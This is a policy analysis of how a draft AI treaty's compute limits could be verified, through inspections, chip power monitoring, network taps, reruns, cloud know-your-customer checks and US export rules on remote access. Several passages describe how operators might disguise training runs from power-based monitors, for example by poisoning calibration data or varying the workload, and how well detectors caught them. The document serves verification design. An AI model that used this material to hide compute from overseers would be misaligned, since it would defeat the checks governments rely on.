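If inspectors arrive at random, the chance that at least one visit falls within a run is 1 − e^(−L/G), where L is the length of the run and G is the average gap between visits. With monthly visits, the chance of arriving during a 28-hour run is about 4%. A 95% chance requires an average gap of about a third of the run's length.

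| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Average gap between visits for a 95% chance of one during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 56 minutes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 39 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 months |

Visiting a site every nine hours would be little different from stationing inspectors there permanently. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that an inspector would recognise the run on sight and that the operator would not pause it when the inspector arrived. Reliable recordings would let inspectors discover a run afterwards, but that may be too late because, as Shavit notes, people can copy a finished model undetected. Large sites therefore need a system that monitors the chips continuously and raises an alarm in time to stop the run.

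Article VII of the draft treaty requires operators to accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their chips. It lets the treaty's technical body choose among resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, and declarations that inspectors confirm by rerunning the work. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Article IV also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present and to approve the run in writing before it starts. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence.

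### Power measurements

A chip's power cable is a good place to monitor it, because an inspector can clamp a sensor around the cable without relying on anything inside the chip. Training also draws power in a recognisable pattern. When a model answers a question, it runs its calculation forwards once for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model, and then an update that applies the corrections.

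Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and fitted a classifier to them. The classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from the data used to fit it. The update step in training was especially easy to recognise.

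They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. The fourth involved training only a small add-on to the model and hiding the brief updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, but detection rose to at least 98% after they added a rule based on the dip in power during an update.

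A classifier of this kind needs examples of cheating, so it may miss a method that an operator has newly invented. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on the declared work and had it flag anything that looked different. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

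The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings, which come from the operator's own chip. When Kimpson mixed 18 short stretches of training into 340 stretches of honest calibration data, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. A simple test would not have exposed it either, because the monitor still recognised undisguised training. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings and repeat them over several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days.

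Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. If each of the 10,000 chips at the hypothetical site produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. They could ignore alarms from only a few chips, since a large run would affect many at once, but nobody has shown how well that would work with thousands of chips and a changing mix of customers.

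A single meter on the building's supply would be much simpler to install. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of the windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, and in small training experiments the disguise raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. The researchers have not yet tried the detector on a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm can set it off.

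Measuring power could also limit how much computing of any type an operator can hide, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the numbers being processed, their format and the chip's settings. Suppose a declared job of 100 operations could use between 1 and 1.5 joules per operation. An inspector would have to accept a reading of 150 joules, so an operator who does the job with 100 joules could use the other 50 joules for hidden work.

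Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turned this into a formula:

hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + slack) ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and the slack is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

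In an analysis based on measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, a power meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real schedules may never reach that upper limit, but one schedule in the analysis hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

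At the hypothetical data center, even 5.9% would equal 590 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. A power meter can help enforce a much higher limit on training, but under the draft treaty inspectors would have to combine it with methods that identify the type of work.

### Network monitoring and reruns

Inspectors could also watch the traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which copy this traffic so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Technicians could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip. According to the report, researchers still have to develop suitable taps and a reliable way to show from the copied traffic that a cluster did only what its operator claimed.

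To check a declaration directly, inspectors can repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a log of the inputs, outputs, model and settings. Inspectors choose entries at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. A language model's outputs normally vary because it selects words partly at random, so *DiFR* (2025) gives the original run and the rerun the same random seed, which makes their outputs nearly identical. The paper includes a small test of commercial services that ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) checks whether recalculated blocks of training and inference work match the originals within a tolerance.

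Reruns can expose a false entry in the log, but not work that the operator left out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the confirmed work and check that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours, and the hypothetical site has 87.6 million in a year. To rule out one such run spread over the year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the site's capacity, including repairs, idle time and failed jobs. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave almost a third unexplained.

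### Limiting connections and cutting power

Physical restrictions could make some of this monitoring unnecessary. Chips used for training exchange large amounts of data with each other, whereas chips used to answer questions mainly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

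A rough calculation shows why these limits could work. One set of corrections for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it to another group over a connection of 10 megabits a second would take more than four hours, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 words a second. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could introduce the limits with minor changes to existing equipment and that inspectors would not have to see any code, but this estimate does not come from a trial.

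The restriction does not prevent training within a group, so the group's size matters. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days. Under the draft treaty, the groups would have to shrink to about 16 chips, which would make it hard to run the largest models. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the restriction, and the draft would ban research into them.

If no method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify continuously that they stay off. Power measurements are much more reliable for this purpose. Scher and colleagues put one H100's power draw at 700 watts, so 16 of them would draw about 11 kilowatts. Nobody would notice this on the main meter of a busy data center using 10 megawatts, but it would stand out in a building where everything was supposed to be off.

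Koopmanschap and Barten regard a full shutdown as the last resort for enforcing the rules at monitored sites, because the authorities can cut the power to all the chips from one place. They consider it an open question whether measurements from outside the chip can cover every case involving hardware without built-in security. Shutdown may therefore be the only reliable option for legacy chips today, but owners would get no value from their hardware while it was off.

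### Staff and money

Shavit estimated that worldwide chip sampling would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and sampling designed to catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would require a sample ten times as large and about 2,300 inspectors. Using Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips would double that number. All of these figures assume that chips have the necessary firmware, which legacy chips lack.

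The IAEA needs so few inspectors because equipment does much of the monitoring. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. That averages two cameras and about 33 seals per facility, with one inspector for every two or three facilities. Nuclear inspectors mostly have to confirm that material has not moved. The same equipment would work well for counting chips, but AI inspectors would also need sensors that can detect forbidden computing.

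The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. If each works 40 hours a week, they can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours, so they have regular access to the plant and get to know it but can't watch it constantly. American slaughterhouses, by contrast, cannot operate unless a government inspector is present.

Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. If the United States and China each wanted someone present, a site would need ten. At an illustrative $300,000 per employee per year, including housing, travel and support, inspection would cost $3 million a year at a site of any size. With H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000, that annual cost would equal about 1% of the chips' value at a site with 10,000 chips, 10% at a site with 1,000, and nearly the full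 value at a site with 100.

Much of the appeal of consolidation is that it would require fewer inspectors. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would need 100 inspectors, while one site with 10,000 would need ten. A banned run would take longer at a smaller site, so governments could make random visits there instead of keeping inspectors on site constantly. For a cluster of 100 chips, a visit every 39 days on average might be enough if the inspectors could recognise the run. Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body's regular budget, so the United States and China would pay at first.

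### Protecting models and customer data

Operators have good reasons to worry about letting inspectors in. A finished model can be worth far more than the chips it runs on, and the same building may hold medical records, trade secrets or military work. The inspectors may come from a rival country. For larger training runs, the draft treaty would also give them supervised access to all the code and data.

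Even a clamp on a power cable can reveal secrets: Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of AI models. But their own classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, so to protect these secrets, inspectors could probably use slower sensors that capture less detail. A meter on the building's supply would also mix the signals of thousands of chips.

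Several measures could limit what inspectors learn. The draft treaty would forbid them to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and would allow more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. Shavit suggests removing the storage from selected chips and taking the chips to a neutral place for inspection, so that inspectors don't have to enter the data center.

For network traffic, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a short code, or hash, for every piece of data that enters or leaves a site. A hash lets someone confirm later that a file is unchanged without revealing its contents. The operator's original data would go only to a secure cluster, which would rerun the work, check it against the rules, and not show the data to the inspectors. The device would miss a hidden radio link or an extra cable,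 so inspectors would still have to search the building for them.

The rerun could take place inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. Because the rerun happens on a separate secure cluster, the legacy chips at the site would not need this feature. The two sides would still have to agree on who builds the cluster, who guards it and what it may report. Baker and colleagues say such clusters do not yet exist. Until they do, an operator who refuses to show inspectors any data may have to accept slow connections between chips or leave the machines switched off.

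## Can vetted cloud providers keep control by selling access?

A cloud provider already has much of what an inspector would need. Its staff control the machine room, its billing system counts the hours each customer uses a chip, and it can close an account within minutes. Under the operator model, only vetted providers would hold covered chips, and these business tools would also be used for public oversight.

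### Selling a chip and renting one out

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, asked for advice about access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally buy. Heim and Egan (2023) replied in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that renting out computers over a network, which the industry calls "infrastructure as a service," gives a government much finer control than selling them.

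| Type of control | After a sale | During a rental |
|---|---|---|
| Which country gets the technology | The government controls the first destination, but not later resale | The provider can block customers by country, if it checks them properly |
| Who uses it | The seller knows only the first buyer | The provider can keep checking identities |
| What they use it for | None | The provider can see how much computing a customer uses, which indicates the scale of the project |
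| Changing the terms later | None | The provider can limit or stop use at any time |

The last row matters most for legacy chips because nobody can reliably disable an H100 remotely once its buyer has taken it away. A cloud provider that keeps the chip can end a customer's access by closing the login session.

A new customer would give the provider its name, its means of payment and the names of the people who own or control it. The provider would check these against official lists such as the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It would then assign chips to the customer and count the chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour is one chip-hour). Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the computing that triggers a full know-your-customer check. The provider would end access for any customer that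 reached the threshold without passing the check.

Cutting off a customer's access achieves little once they have downloaded a finished model, so a provider, like an inspector, has to recognise a forbidden training run before it ends.

### What a provider can see

The meter gives a provider its firmest evidence. At 989 trillion operations a second, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If a customer rents 1,000 of them for 30 days, it uses 720,000 chip-hours:

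720,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice the draft treaty's limit on training. The figure is how much computing the customer could have done at that speed, and perfectly efficient work with 8-bit numbers would double it. But the customer may instead have trained a dozen small models, left half the chips idle, or used a finished model to answer questions all month.

Network traffic can help distinguish these cases. Training traffic mostly stays inside the cluster, while a service that answers questions regularly sends small messages to many outside addresses and is usually quieter at night. Heim and Egan list these patterns, along with the type of cluster a customer orders, as possible warning signs. They describe this as early research, and a customer who knew the signs could try to imitate permitted use.

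A provider normally cannot see what a computation is for. It can ask the customer, but Heim and Egan note that the answer is difficult to verify. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider cannot read it. The provider still measures how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it cannot tell whether the model being trained will be used to design medicines or malware. Heim and Egan would not require providers to inspect code or data, because they expect that doing so would anger the industry and drive customers away from American providers.

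### The threshold determines how many customers need checking

Heim and Egan would require full checks only for customers who use enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They took the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A run of that size would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. It would cost at least $350 million at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour. Fewer than a dozen developers worked on that scale at the time, and a provider would almost certainly notice one. Heim and Egan add that anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider.

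The draft treaty would require much more of providers. By the same arithmetic, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $3.5 million, and 10²² FLOP, the point at which training would need approval, would cost only $35,000. Many university laboratories and small companies spend that much. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a customer could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days with 512 chips, the most allowed without special negotiation.

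Heim and Egan expect compliance costs to be manageable because few customers would be subject to the checks. In finance, by contrast, checks apply to every customer and to every transaction above $10,000, and they cost the United States and Canada about $56.7 billion in 2022. With a threshold of $35,000, cloud checks would be much more like those in finance. The argument that providers can police their customers cheaply is therefore strong for the largest training runs but much weaker for the limits that would require confining small clusters.

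### One customer at several providers

A customer can also divide its work so that no single provider sees the whole. Using providers one after another is much easier than training on several at once, because the links between them are slow. A developer could train a model at one provider, save it, and continue at the next. If it split the training equally among four providers, each would record a quarter of the total, and none would reach even the 50% warning.

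This practice is called structuring, a banking term for dividing cash into deposits too small to report. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. They also recommend that providers report to the government every six months how much computing each region rents, since a sudden rise in medium-sized orders could indicate structuring.

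Comparing customer lists works only if the customer uses the same name everywhere. A developer could set up four companies and have each buy access from a different provider, so the lists would have to include the people behind each company. Providers would depend on company registers to identify them, and some countries' registers do not name the real owners.

### How US policy moved from buyers to users

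American export rules long treated rented computing much more leniently than shipped chips. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese company barred from importing them.

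The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to choose which data centers received the chips. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an approval for data centers abroad. An approved operator could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it accepted reviews by American officials. The scheme resembled a system of vetted providers at declared sites, but it was voluntary. An operator could still apply for ordinary licences or operate in a country where it did not need one.

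The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, would have extended the idea to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by a trade law firm, describes two classes of approved operator. "Universal" operators, from the United States and certain allied countries, could have built data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single approval. "National" operators could have come from any country that was not arms-embargoed, but their approval would have been narrower.

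Approved operators would have had to meet strict security standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, as well as compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Small buyers would have avoided most of these requirements. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes an exception for shipments of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

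The diffusion rule also called for providers to look into their customers' purposes. It restricted exports of some powerful models as well as chips, so a provider could become an accomplice if a customer trained such a model and sent it abroad without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask customers whether they intended to export the model, though a dishonest customer could have answered no.

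The diffusion rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until mid-May to comply, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so they never had to. BIS then planned to remove it by the end of the 2026 fiscal year in September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), but removed it in November. The rule is therefore evidence of what a government was willing to demand of providers, but not of whether the demands would have worked.

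On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers had to show that buyers would check their own customers and control remote access. The United States was therefore relying on know-your-customer checks by companies in the country it was trying to restrict. BIS also required a list of remote users who were located in, or had parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

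In March 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have required on-site inspections for the largest orders. By August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* was describing a cut-down version of the diffusion rule. The version BIS issued in November relies mainly on licences and operators' own checks of their customers.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

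The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended export controls to rented computing. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule's text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

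An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

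**Covered chips.** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the rule covers export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include the H100 and servers that contain such chips. The rule also covers related software and technology, but not memory chips sold separately. An American chip built into a foreign server is still covered, however small its share of the server's value.

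The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Capacity at several data centers counts together if they are networked to share work as a single system.

The threshold limits a customer's computing speed but not its total computation. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days and could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 46 days. They would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule could therefore slow a Chinese company trying to train a frontier model, but it would be almost useless for enforcing the draft treaty.

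The rule can apply to chips that left the factory years ago, because US export law treats a change in how someone abroad uses a controlled item as a kind of transfer. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later begins to supply significant computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original export. The chips can stay where they are, and other customers can keep using them.

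Data centers that already served such companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens their supply of new chips, so it matters more to operators who want to expand than to those content with their old H100s. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

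The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been lenient about installed chips before. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that supplying these chips to a company with a Chinese parent still required a licence, wherever the company operated. But data centers that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). Ordering them to switch the chips off would have been much more disruptive than controlling new sales.

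An operator does not need a licence to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. An operator can easily count a customer's chips, but verifying that the customer uses them for recommendations is difficult, and may be impossible if the workload is encrypted. A Chinese online retailer might have honest reasons to rent 5,000 chips for recommendations, and could then train a language model on them at night.

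Data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. An operator therefore has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, add up what it supplies across linked sites, and watch for changes. Failing to ask is no defence, because export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

For a hypothetical Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s installed before the rule, the outcome would depend on the customer:

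| Service from the installed chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer, already under way when the rule began | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
| The same service, starting later | Yes, before it starts |
| 700 H100s for that developer, with no other such customer | No |
| 700 H100s for it at each of two linked data centers | Yes, because the 1,400 count together |
| A new service of 2,000 H100s for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No |
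| 2,000 H100s for a German carmaker without a Chinese parent | No |

A separate part of the rule would apply if the operator wanted to import more chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

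According to the Federal Register text, the rule took effect on publication, November 19, with a 90-day period only for data centers that already served the restricted companies. Press reports differ on this timing. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule would start in 90 days, while Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences. Johnson also places the restricted data centers in embargoed countries, but the new control mainly concerns data centers elsewhere that serve companies from those countries.

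### Megaspeed and trust in intermediaries

All of this depends on the provider keeping the chips and telling the truth about its customers. Megaspeed, a data center company that bought Nvidia chips, is the best-known case where people doubt both. Much of what the press has reported about it is still only alleged.

Inquisitr, citing The Hill, describes Megaspeed as based in Singapore. It also reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Johnson writes that she reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are also examining whether she is a Chinese government asset. The technology news outlet The Information has alleged that the ties between the two enabled more than $7 billion in chip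 sales to China. None of these claims or suspicions is a finding by a court or regulator that Megaspeed or either person broke the law.

The allegations also involve different kinds of conduct. Sending chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia generally would not have been, at least before November 2026, even if every customer was Chinese. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, and if its ultimate parent is in China, its suppliers would have needed licences since November 2023 to sell it advanced chips, even for use in Singapore.

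Whatever investigators conclude, the case exposes a weakness in relying on each company to vet its customers. The chipmaker is supposed to check the provider, and the provider is supposed to check its own customers, but each earns money when it approves a customer. A personal relationship between a supplier's chief executive and a buyer's executive makes the supplier's check harder to trust, even if nobody diverted any chips. A licensing authority would need its own evidence of where the chips are and who owns the provider.

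### What Fleet Intelligence adds

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could supply some of that evidence. According to Nvidia's December 2025 description, the software sends readings about each GPU to an online dashboard, which groups machines by physical or cloud location. An operator can use it to find faulty or overheating chips. The same records could show that a group of chips had disappeared or that a supposedly full data center was mostly idle. Schilling's *KI-Chip-Exporte* reports that Nvidia wants tighter control over where its chips operate and who accesses them through the cloud.

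Foreign cloud companies will now have to use the service, so a provider that secretly shipped its chips away would have to explain why they had stopped reporting. But legacy chips provide weaker evidence because they lack the cryptographic check that Nvidia reserves for newer generations, and a dishonest operator might be able to send false readings. A chip's location also doesn't show who is renting it, so the provider would still have to identify its customers. Inspectors would still have to count some of the chips in person.

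Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be collecting evidence about its own customers. Discovering a large diversion could lose it a customer and expose its own failure to check. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving the readings directly and comparing them with sales records and inspections.

### Would providers make good gatekeepers?

A government could deal with a few dozen large cloud operators far more easily than with every laboratory that wants to train a model. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is about enough for the hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s. American technology companies own most of these data centers, and only a minority contain AI chips. The operators already have the billing records, and many AI developers already rent because building a large data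 center is expensive.

Vetted cloud providers have a commercial incentive not to investigate their customers closely. At $5 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 2,000 H100s around the clock pays almost $88 million a year. A provider that investigates too thoroughly may lose that income to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Heim and Egan acknowledge that some companies follow only the letter of the law, partly because directors have a duty to shareholders. They see this as a reason to make checks compulsory rather than leave them to existing business practice.

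Penalties can change providers' incentives. Nvidia has already responded to the November rule by warning customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). But if a rule requires only paperwork, a provider can comply by collecting documents without verifying them. Authorities would have to test providers' checks, for example by posing as customers with false ownership documents, and be willing to withdraw a large provider's approval. Withdrawing approval would be difficult if hospitals and banks depended on the same provider.

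Heavy penalties also give providers a reason to refuse anyone who looks doubtful. A provider loses little by turning away a small foreign start-up, but might lose its licence by accepting the wrong one. The start-up would have nowhere else to go, because it could not hold its own chips. Some large cloud companies also develop models or partner with developers, so they would control access for their own or their partners' competitors, and could see from metered usage how fast those competitors were growing. Confinement would increase this power by concentrating the market. At a minimum, customers would need published grounds for refusal and a right of appeal to someone other than the provider.

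Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that strict American rules could send customers to providers in less regulated countries, and that American companies might transfer overseas data centers to foreign owners. They therefore opposed blanket restrictions by country and preferred to bar specific organisations. BIS has since taken a tougher approach, with a threshold of about 758 H100s for whole countries. This approach avoids part of the problem they foresaw by attaching the duty to the chip, so selling the data center to a foreign company does not remove the duty. In the five countries with a high risk of diversion, the exemption for American companies also gives operators a reason to stay American.

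Legal authority over a chip is still much weaker than access to the building. If a foreign operator ignored the rule, BIS could cut off its supplies, but it could not send an officer to disconnect a Chinese customer. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. Such threats work best against countries that want more American chips. They may also provoke retaliation, which China's Commerce Ministry has already warned of, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In a treaty that included China, each government could license its own providers, but each would want to check that the other's providers were honest.

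Know-your-customer checks are of little use when the provider is its own customer. A company that trains models in its own data center already knows who is using the chips and why, and it may have the most to gain from a forbidden run. Even if it had to keep the same records as other providers, an outsider would still have to verify them, so the largest developers would need on-site inspectors as well as approval.

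## How many chips would have to move, and what would it cost?

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites large enough to stay where they are under the draft treaty's size rules. The chips that would have to move are in small clusters, which probably hold between 3% and 10% of the total capacity, although nobody has counted them. Moving a cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $5 million in the first year, mostly for space in the new building. Smaller clusters would cost more per chip to move.

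### Who owns the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in their total to named companies. The numbers come from Epoch AI and appear to be H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The unit matters when planning a move, because one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

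At the end of 2025, the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, as Epoch AI estimates. Adding its figures for other large owners gives this distribution:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
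| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia capacity in the last row, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates. The row also includes national AI projects and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. It probably includes most of the chips smuggled to China too, since the Chinese row covers only official sales.

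A government could therefore reach the owners of more than three-quarters of the capacity by contacting seven companies. It would still have to ask them where the chips are, because each may keep its chips in many buildings across several countries.

### Large sites and small clusters

Epoch AI also tracks individual sites, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American data centers with about 15% of world capacity, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, it covered 99 sites, and its *Methodology* for the site database estimates that they hold 46% of world capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Coverage grew both because Epoch AI widened its search and because very large new sites were built.

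Nearly all of these sites could stay where they are. CoreWeave's disclosures imply that each H100 needs 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and network but not cooling, so 10,000 H100s need about 15 megawatts. A few of the tracked sites are below 50 megawatts, but even 50 megawatts would power 34,000 H100s.

Some of the remaining 54% of capacity is in larger clusters. Epoch AI warns that its database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could hold up to 68,000 H100s each. A data center missing from the database can therefore be several times larger than the size at which the draft lets chips stay.

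Much less public information is available about the smallest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide with more than 0.1 megawatts of power, enough for about 68 H100s, but most of them may contain no AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists just over 500 systems.

No count of chips by cluster size is available, so the shares in the third column are assumptions based on who owns the chips. The draft would move chips in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents. Large cloud companies probably keep very little of their capacity in clusters that small, while smaller owners probably keep a much larger share of theirs there.

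| Owners | Capacity, in H100-equivalents | Assumed share in clusters below 1,000 | Capacity that would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI | 15.7 million | 0.5–2% | 0.1–0.3 million |
| Chinese companies and everyone else | 4.5 million | 10–40% | 0.45–1.8 million |
| Total | 20.2 million | 3–10% | 0.5–2.1 million |

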